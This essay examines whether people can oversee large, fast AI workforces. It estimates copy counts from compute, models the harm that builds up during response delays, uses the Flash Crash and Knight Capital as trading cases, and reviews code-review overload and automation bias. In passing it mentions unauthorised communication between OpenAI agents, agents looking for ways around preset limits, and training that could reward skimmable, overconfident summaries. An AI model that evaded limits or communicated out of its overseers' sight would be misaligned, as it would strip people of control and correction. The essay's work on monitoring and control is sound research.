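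The 500,000-token figure measures how much the models wrote during those runs, not whether they finished a day's worth of a researcher's work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 1.6 and 16 times as many tokens per human working day, which lowers the estimate to between about 1 million and 12 million. "At least millions" is therefore a reasonable reading of the token counts, but Chan and colleagues borrowed Epoch AI's method, so their result doesn't independently support Epoch AI's.

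The next table puts the four calculations together.

| Basis for one worker's day | Needed per day | Daily capacity assumed | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 19 trillion tokens | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 0.8–8 million tokens | 19 trillion tokens | 2.4–24 million |
| Models on AI research tasks | 500,000 tokens | 10 trillion tokens | 20 million |
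| Operations in a human brain | 8.6 × 10^19 operations | 10^25 operations | about 100,000 |

The amount of AI hardware has grown since these estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. That is about 17 times as many as two years before. On the same estimates, Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to run models for customers and the rest for research and training.

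Half of 1.74 million is 870,000, or 1.8 times the 480,000 in the earlier estimate. If nothing else changed, the median of 7 million digital workers would have risen to nearly 13 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports outside forecasts that imply another fourfold increase in compute in 2026 for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI would then end the year with about 50 million digital workers, if new models need as much compute per token as GPT-5 and use as many tokens per task. This is a rough extension of an already rough estimate.

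The cost of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. Chan and colleagues cite data showing that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Some of this comes from cheaper chips, but much of it comes from better software, which lets the same chips run more copies. Developers have spent part of the savings on larger models and longer reasoning, so the number of copies of their newest model has grown much more slowly than the price data might suggest.

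There are also limits to how much hardware one company can get. Buyers had acquired the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five largest developers together probably used less than half of the chips in operation. A billion digital workers at the 2025 exchange rate would need nearly 70 million. Dean forecast a world total of 100 million by the end of 2027, and his forecast of 18 million for 2025 was close to the actual total. But if leading companies keep quadrupling their hardware while the world's supply triples, they will eventually have no more chips to take over from others. In Epoch AI's example, the top two companies start with 20% of the world's supply and use about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply does.

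Most existing chips are also already in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. To run millions of copies on its own project, a company would have to take chips from paying customers or from its own training and experiments.

### More copies or faster copies

A company must also choose between running more copies and running each one faster. Dean works out both extremes for 1,000 hypothetical chips that a leading AI company might design for itself by 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes (TB) of fast memory and can read 720 TB per second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB.

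Along with the parameters, a chip has to read a record of what the copy has processed so far, called the KV cache, each time it generates a token. Each copy has its own cache, about 0.025 TB in this example, but copies that run together can share one reading of the parameters. The speed of each copy is therefore:

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ (size of parameters + number of copies × size of each cache)

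To run as many copies as possible, the company loads the whole model onto every chip. The parameters and some reserved space leave 11 TB free on each chip, enough for the caches of 440 copies. To produce one token for every copy, the chip reads 5 TB of parameters and 11 TB of caches, or 16 TB in all. At 720 TB per second, it can do this 45 times a second. A thousand chips can therefore run 440,000 copies, each at 45 tokens per second.

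To make each copy run as fast as possible, the company spreads each loaded model over ten chips and lets only ten copies share it. The ten chips together can read 7,200 TB per second, and they need to read only about 5.3 TB to generate one token for every copy, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens per second. But a thousand chips form only 100 such groups, so they run only 1,000 copies in total.

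The fast copies run 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many of them. Total output falls about fifteenfold, from 19.8 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. Most of the loss occurs because each read of the parameters now serves ten copies instead of 440.

| Use of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as possible | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
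| Dean's expected average, early 2027 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| As fast as possible | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The middle row comes from Dean's forecast of 300,000 copies on 4,000 chips. By his figures, a company could run its copies five times as fast as in the first row and lose only about 13% of its total output. The losses become severe only when very few copies share each reading of the parameters. So a developer can have a large number of copies running well above human speed, but not the maximum number at the maximum speed. Even the slowest copies in the table generate tokens at three to six times the speed of human thought.

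These chips don't exist, and Dean's calculation leaves out some delays when chips exchange data. He is fairly confident that including them wouldn't change the curves much. His 300,000 copies would use only 6% of the company's computing power. If the company used all of its hardware in the same way, it could run about 5 million copies.

### How many agents companies actually run

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Bloomberg reporter Shirin Ghaffary gives the number as "over 30,000" in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Both figures come from Anthropic, so they aren't independent. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies had about 10,000 employees in total.

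Anthropic's hardware could run many more than 30,000 agents. If the company used half of the chips it had at the end of 2025 to run models, and its models needed as much computation per token as GPT-5, those chips could run about 2.7 million copies at 100 tokens per second. The 30,000 agents are about 1% of that. The comparison is rough, because the 30,000 excludes copies that work for Anthropic's customers and because agents spend some of their time waiting for other software. But the number of agents doing the company's own work seems to depend more on how Anthropic chooses to use its hardware than on how many copies the hardware could run.

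OpenAI also runs millions of copies at once, in a sense. If ChatGPT sends 4 billion messages a day and each takes 40 seconds to generate, an average of nearly 2 million copies are running at any moment. But most of them answer one person's question and then stop. They share no task and usually have no information about one another, so they are very different from a workforce of 2 million. The number of copies that people have to supervise as a single operation is closer to Anthropic's 30,000, or to the 64 that ported Bun.

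CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any of the research work that Anthropic measured. In the 26% that it "leads", Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

### Do more copies mean more work?

Tokens are a poor measure of work. The METR conversion comes from software tasks, and current AI can't do many human jobs however many tokens it generates. Epoch AI says that 7 million digital workers could not take over 7 million people's jobs. Chan and colleagues add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. But where AI can do a task, its low price gives companies a strong reason to use it heavily. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 from a software engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5.

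Extra copies may also duplicate one another's work. Human researchers do this too, but the problem could be worse for copies of one model, which have all learned the same things and may well try the same idea first. Chan and colleagues use a formula in which the pace of progress grows with E^λ, where E is the amount of research labour. If λ is less than 1, doubling the labour less than doubles the pace, as we would expect if some researchers repeat others' work.

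In the historical data that Chan and colleagues use, however, λ averages 1.40 across three areas of AI research, which would mean that doubling the researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That figure is hard to take literally, because computing power grew during the same period and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from better hardware. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have tested such formulas on growth of a few percent a year, and that the formulas may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour. The data therefore can't be used to predict how much one more AI researcher would add to ten million others.

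The third objection is that large workforces need managing. A company that suddenly acquired a million workers would have to decide what each should do and in what order, keep them from undoing one another's changes, and combine the results. This is manageable for simple, repeated jobs such as sorting documents, but much harder for a research programme, where one group's results change what another group should do. Even the 64 copies in the Bun port got in one another's way at first, although that job was unusually easy to divide.

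Some difficulties of managing people don't apply to copies of an AI. Copies don't need to be recruited or trained one by one, and a manager can give them all the same background information at once. Companies are also unlikely to go from no copies to a million overnight, so they have time to learn. Most importantly, they can use AI as managers too.

The management objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a million copies would achieve a million times as much as one, but it is less reassuring about oversight. If each manager looks after ten subordinates, a million workers need 111,111 managers in six layers. Just 111 people could fill the top three layers, but they would be responsible for about 1.1 million AI workers and managers, and nearly everything they knew about the work would reach them through copies of the same model.

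## Can people intervene in time when AI acts faster than they do?

Anyone in charge of a large AI workforce has to notice trouble and stop it before it spreads, and the faster the AIs work, the less time there is to do so. Drivers face a simpler version of this problem. A driver going 30 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, and better brakes don't shorten that distance.

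The best-documented cases come from automated trading, where software buys and sells far faster than its operators can follow. In two failures, people reacted too slowly to prevent the damage, but in one of them an automatic limit halted the central market within about a second of a plunge.

### The argument from reaction time

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart use the image of a car's stopping distance in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a wiki page from 2024. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) Their argument has four premises:

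1. Advancing AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change gives people less control over what happens, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people play a negligible part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

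"Speed" has four meanings in this argument. First, AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. Second, developers may release new AI systems faster than earlier inventors released technologies of similar importance, leaving less time to learn from early accidents. Third, AI may invent other things, such as weapons, unusually fast. Fourth, society may change faster as a result. The first kind of speed may give an operator only seconds or hours to respond, while the other three challenge legislatures and regulators, which usually take months or years to act.

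AI Impacts also lists objections, including that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. This is a serious objection to claims about faster invention and social change, but it hardly applies to faster action, since leading models already generate text several times as fast as people can think.

The second premise is plausible but incomplete. Grace and her co-authors count several activities as control: noticing problems, responding before they grow, foreseeing them, and understanding a situation before choosing what to do. People foresee problems before the machine starts, so its speed doesn't reduce the time they have to do this. A household fuse cuts off a dangerous current faster than anyone could reach the switch, but people are still in control in the sense that an engineer chose the current at which it melts.

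People can also lose control while keeping the formal right to decide. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, gives military targeting as an example. Software can cut the time from finding a target to attacking it from hours to minutes or seconds, so an officer who must approve each attack may have little time to judge it. People also tend to trust machines. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

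The fourth premise extends the argument from accidents to existential risk, and it has the least support. AI Impacts concedes that deliberate steering may not matter much to whether civilisations survive, and that a prediction of something as rare as human extinction should meet a high standard of proof. Evidence from trading can show how much damage a fast system does before people regain control of it, but it can't settle either of these points.

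### A simple model of delay

We can estimate that damage with a short formula:

harm = rate of action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) × lasting harm per action

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each taking 10 actions a minute, and a bad instruction makes every action a mistake. Together they make 10,000 mistakes a minute. If people need 40 minutes to notice, 15 to decide what to do and 5 to shut the agents down, the agents will have made 600,000 mistakes in the hour. A person making the same mistake once a minute would have made 60. Increasing the agents' speed has the same effect as increasing their number, so 100 agents working ten times as fast would do the same damage.

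If the company can undo 99% of the 600,000 mistakes, only 6,000 remain. But if an employee needs one minute to undo each of the other 594,000, the repair will take 9,900 hours, or about five years of one person's work. Restoring a backup copy might take only minutes. Some actions are reversible only for a while. A company can correct a wrong price on its website, but this is harder after a thousand customers have paid it.

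AI Impacts also objects that AI will speed up the detection of problems as well as the problems themselves. According to the formula, the harm stays the same if the agents and the whole response both become ten times as fast. If only detection becomes faster, the response still takes at least as long as people need to decide and act. The figures in the table are for a case where monitoring software notices the fault at once and people still need 20 minutes to respond. The table also includes a preset limit, which stops all the agents automatically after 1,000 actions until someone has checked their work.

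| Arrangement | Time until the agents stop | Mistakes | Mistakes left after undoing 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People detect, decide and stop | 60 minutes | 600,000 | 6,000 |
| Software detects, people decide and stop | 20 minutes | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| The same, with agents ten times as fast | 20 minutes | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Preset limit of 1,000 actions | 6 seconds | 1,000 | 10 |
| The same, with agents ten times as fast | 0.6 seconds | 1,000 | 10 |

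Instant detection cuts the harm to a third, but if the agents also become ten times faster, the harm ends up greater than it was before. With the preset limit, the harm no longer depends on the agents' speed. However, the limit also interrupts agents that are working properly, and a low limit would do so constantly.

The formula assumes that the rate of action and the harm per action stay constant. In a market, both can rise as the trouble grows.

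### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and share trading. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) analyses the trading records and quotes the official account at length. The official account drew partly on an early version of this study, so the two are not independent.

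The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. The program would therefore sell slowly in a quiet market, but faster when panic or rapid reselling raised the volume. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

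In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the price of the E-mini fell by 5.1%. By 2:45:28, outstanding offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

The last part of the fall was too fast for anyone to follow. In Senate testimony for CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, Duffy (2010) reported that the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. The drop set off an automatic safeguard that paused trading for five seconds. The market reopened at 1,056.75 points and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

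The pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return, since the price began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed. But the low price might have attracted buyers even without the pause, and a single case can't rule that out. Kirilenko and colleagues nevertheless recommend wider use of such pauses. They conclude that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could.

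The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders completed more than 20,000 transactions in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, as the SEC explained in testimony after the crash, but the 60% threshold excluded anyone who had sold at a 50% loss.

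Kirilenko and colleagues think that flash crashes shake some people's confidence but probably have little effect on how well markets allocate money and risk. The crash is therefore much better evidence that fast systems can act faster than their operators can respond than that this causes lasting disaster.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

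Knight's order-sending software contained an old routine called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that detected when Power Peg had filled a customer's order, and did not retest the routine. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with the switch on, the eighth server started the old routine, which kept trading after those orders were filled.

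The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second, about nine times the rate of the 1,000 agents in the example above. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. But senior employees saw unusually large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so the failure was not mainly one of detection. Staff spent nearly all of the 45 minutes finding the cause and trying to stop it.

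Several things slowed Knight's staff down. The positions appeared in an account that also held trades from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, and it didn't display the limits staff were supposed to watch for. Knight also had no clear rule for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which started the old routine on those servers too.

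Knight could have disconnected first and looked for the cause afterwards. That would have interrupted service to its customers, but people don't need to understand a fault before they stop a system that is safe to switch off. If they agree beforehand on what should trigger a shutdown, they need much less time to decide.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed the limit in less than a second.

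This case supports the objection that people can govern fast machines through limits set in advance, but it also shows how such limits fail. In November 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic controls on their orders. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. In October 2011, a different mistake cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, and the firm responded with changes aimed at that particular mistake. After the larger loss, Daniel Hawke, a senior SEC enforcement official, said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component of each system failed.

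The column in The Straits Times borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for cases where a person takes the blame for the failure of a complex automated system. In Knight's case, the SEC faulted the firm's controls rather than the technician who missed a server, noting that a second technician's check could have caught the omission. Knight agreed to pay $12 million. According to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with another trading company, Getco.

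### Do circuit breakers work?

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far. The SEC told Congress that, within weeks of the Flash Crash, exchanges proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved more than 10% in five minutes. Circuit breakers for the whole market had existed since 1988, and regulators approved a revised version in May 2012, two years after the crash. Under the revised rules, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

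The market reached the first threshold four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The exchanges and several trading firms reviewed the results in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | Change in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
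| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The circuit breakers promptly halted trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, including on 16 March, when the market had been open for one second. All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker. Prices swung less after trading resumed, at roughly the level of other turbulent days that spring. But there was no similar market without a halt to compare against, and the reviewers were judging a system they helped to run. The halts gave people time to think but didn't change the bad news, and on three of the four days the index finished lower than it had been when trading stopped.

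The same days also allow a comparison between automatic and manual controls. CME's computers did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff had to halt trading in the affected futures by hand. The New York Stock Exchange had opened a conference call before each halt to warn them that one was likely, but they still took about a minute to act. Traders exchanged a total of about 4,400 contracts during the four delays. At the rate in the earlier example, a one-minute delay would allow 10,000 actions.

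Circuit breakers also miss failures that don't affect what they measure. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake, and the SEC found that in 37 of them the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trading dominated the market. A pause triggered by a 10% move would have missed most of the faulty trading, while limits on the firm's own positions would have covered all of it.

### From trading programs to AI agents

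Exchanges can halt a market because the trades pass through them. Similarly, a company that runs AI agents in its own data centres can switch them off, but it can't switch off anyone else's. Switching off an agent also doesn't stop programs it has already started on other people's computers. If thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can switch off all the copies at once.

Exchanges can also cancel a trade because they keep the official record of who bought what. Most other actions have no such record to amend. A company can ask people to delete a confidential file that its agent sent them, but it can't make them forget what they read. Such actions keep their full weight in the formula, however quickly the company responds.

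Choosing a limit is also harder. A broker can cap the value of its positions because it knows that large unexpected positions are dangerous. A company can similarly cap how much an agent spends, how many messages it sends or how many files it deletes. These caps work against large numbers of ordinary mistakes, but they don't stop an agent from sending one message that contains a password. To prevent that kind of harm, the company has to restrict what the agent can reach or inspect the message before it goes out. A capable agent may also look for a way around a limit, which the mutual fund's selling program could not do.

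The speed of AI matters less when people are very slow to recognise a problem. According to War on the Rocks, unauthorised communication between OpenAI's agents had been visible inside the company since May 2026, but OpenAI did not understand its significance until July. Agents working at human speed could also have done a great deal in that time.

AI Impacts' remaining objection is that the argument may prove too much, because it seems to apply to many technologies that few people fear. It does apply beyond AI, since Knight's software was ordinary code. The objection is a good reason not to infer extinction from speed alone, but it doesn't show that controls are unnecessary, because people made many other fast machines tolerable by adding them. AI agents are harder to control this way to the extent that they do many kinds of work, each needing its own limits, and that people give them new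 work before anyone has learned where those limits should be.

Limits can also be so strict that people don't keep them. The working group on circuit breakers rejected a lower threshold of 5%, citing the industry's earlier experience with triggers that were too low. Stock markets already close every night, so a 15-minute halt does little harm. A false alarm would do more harm at a hospital or power company that relied on AI agents around the clock, and its managers would have a stronger reason to raise the limit or switch it off.

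## Can people check the amount of work that AI systems produce?

A preset limit can stop an agent that does far too much of one thing, but somebody still has to judge whether its ordinary work is good. This takes time even when the work is easy to follow, so a reviewer who understands every line of a program may still be unable to read all the programs that arrive in a day.

Research on AI oversight has mostly dealt with how people could judge output too advanced for them to understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human review long before the output becomes that advanced. They cite the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code any more.

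The best field evidence comes from a company that doubled its programmers' output with AI. The share of code changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell by nearly half, but the usual signs of faulty code did not increase.

### Two hundred checks for three hundred changes

Suppose ten reviewers can check 200 changes to a program each day, spending 24 minutes on each. AI agents then start submitting 300. The reviewers can respond in three ways:

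- They can let 100 changes wait. The backlog grows by 100 a day, and after 20 working days it contains 2,000 changes, or ten days' work.
- They can skip 100 changes.
- They can spend a third less time on each change, or 16 minutes.

When reviewers skip changes they don't have time to read, the number of faults that get through can grow much faster than output. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious fault, and a reviewer who takes the full 24 minutes finds 80% of those faults. At 200 changes a day, an average of four are faulty and 0.8 get through. At 300 a day, the team still misses 0.8 among the 200 changes it reads, and another two get through among the 100 it skips. A 50% rise in output therefore lets through 3.5 times as many faults. Spending 16 minutes on each of the 300 changes would let fewer faults through than skipping 100 of them, as long as reviewers still found more than about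 53% of the faults.

The company could also hire five more reviewers, but they would need time to learn the code, and the agents' output might grow again in the meantime. Or it could have other AI systems do some of the checking, which helps only to the extent that those systems are reliable.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company that went through such an increase. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for review, and merging it adds the changes to the program. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

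Developers began using AI at different times. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that point. To account for anything that affected the whole company, they also compared these changes with those of developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This design is weaker than a randomised trial because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

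The average active developer at the company submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. more cautiously estimate that AI use multiplied the number by 1.46. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Because more developers were active too, the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. On average, each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

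The next table applies the review rates in the study to this growth, starting from 100 pull requests.

| Human review received | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. So each reviewer seems to have done about as much careful reviewing as before, while most of the additional work was approved without comment or received no human review. Comments are an imperfect measure of care, since a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to say. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

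The company's changes also took longer to get from the first piece of work to the end of review. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 114 hours, up from 63 hours. Overall delays later shrank, but He and colleagues attribute this to changes bypassing careful human review rather than to faster reviewing.

None of this led to an obvious drop in quality. Engineers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the study found that they were no more likely to follow merged AI-written code with a repair than with a new feature.

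These results could mean that quality did not fall. Half the pull requests had passed without comment even before the target, so perhaps much of the lost human review had been finding few faults. The AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people would have found.

But some faults may not have surfaced yet. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality when the people who approve merges have less time to review them, and code is reverted only after someone notices a problem. The study has no data on security holes, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain. Pull requests that fix bugs also grew faster than any other kind. At April 2026 levels of AI use, their number per developer was 2.6 times what it had been, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones, and AI tools write clearer titles,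 which may have made fixes easier to count.

The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, at least in an enthusiastic company with generous AI budgets. It is much weaker evidence about faults that are rare or take years to cause trouble. Careful reviewers matter most for these faults, because tests and users soon find many of the others.

Other projects show similar signs of limited attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By mid-2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests with traceable AI use as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on those without detected AI use. The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code as before, so the rate would have fallen to about a third even if reviewers had written the same number of comments. Wordier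 code could also explain part of the fall. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024.

### Why people approve faulty work

More time would not solve the whole problem, because people often accept mistakes from a machine that they would not make themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for it. The radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

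| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The experimenters had made up the suggestions and included many errors, so these figures don't show how often a real product would mislead a radiologist.

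The effect also appears in much simpler tasks. In the experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 169 people classified images of tissue samples. On ten images for which the AI gave bad advice, people who saw the advice made an average of 2.21 mistakes, and people who didn't made 0.69. The difference is 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider a medium-sized effect.

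Other studies have found smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military identification decisions, found that members of the general public switched to wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets at West Point, the American military academy, 3.9% of the time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected their own mistake with the AI's help in 29. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

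Participants in both of these studies gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they had something to compare it with. This may be one reason the effects were smaller. People who review an agent's finished work usually have no answer of their own to check it against.

AI advice can be useful despite automation bias. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. At those rates, the feedback helps on average if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time. But an overseer's job is to catch the AI's errors, and the advice makes people less accurate when the AI is wrong.

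Warnings and training don't reliably stop people from following bad AI advice. In one experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants made mistakes on 35% of the images with bad advice when they had no warning and 32% when they had one. People without AI help made mistakes on 4% of the same kind of image. The warning helped more in the second phase, when the rates were 24% without it and 15% with it. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors still scored significantly worse at diagnosis than those who received sound advice.

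Effort also affects how well people check AI work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. A reviewer with 300 changes to read has the same reason to let a doubtful one pass, because every objection leaves less time for the rest.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to supervising an agent, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but when faulty code passed the tests, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The tasks were small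 and participants had time to examine them, so too much work was not the cause.

### How supervising agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of today's agents makes these weaknesses worse. The person overseeing an agent is often also its user, who wants the task finished. The agent repeatedly stops to ask for permission, and after enough harmless requests, people approve new ones without reading them. Anyone who does want to check has to search through long records of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions, which the agent produces faster than a person can read.

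Over time, the overseer may also lose the skill needed to judge the work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the machine handles the routine cases and people get little practice before they have to deal with a difficult one. People also pay less attention when a system works well. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking a system's work at first, then deciding it was doing a good job and leaving it alone.

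Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers use people's reactions to train and evaluate models. If they count a tired user's approval as a sign of good work, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next user less likely to check the work closely. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and have not measured it.

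One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent prompts them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They add that AI may change faster than people can adjust.

Proposed remedies include grouping related actions for review together, leaving routine checks to software, and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. Employers can rotate reviewers, give them breaks and stop rewarding them for the amount they approve. They can also plant known errors in the work. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the company knows that this person misses about 40% of that kind of error, which neither a merge rate nor a revert rate could reveal. But such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and some of the other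 proposals are new and untested.

### Can people check a sample instead?

People could supervise far more AI work than they can read if they used the methods that factories and large organisations already use. Factory inspectors test samples, machines measure every item for common defects, and managers give most of their attention to decisions that could do serious harm.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point out that computer security teams have already made this change. When there was too much network traffic to record, they began logging a sample, such as one in every 1,000 packets, and watched the riskiest systems more closely. Anthropic uses a similar approach to detect forbidden content. It runs a check that needs little computation on all traffic and a more intensive one on the small share that looks suspicious, which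 cut the additional computation from 23% to about 1%.

Sampling works well when faults are frequent, independent of one another and easy to recognise, and when people can still repair the ones they missed. If a share p of all items is faulty and someone checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty item is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

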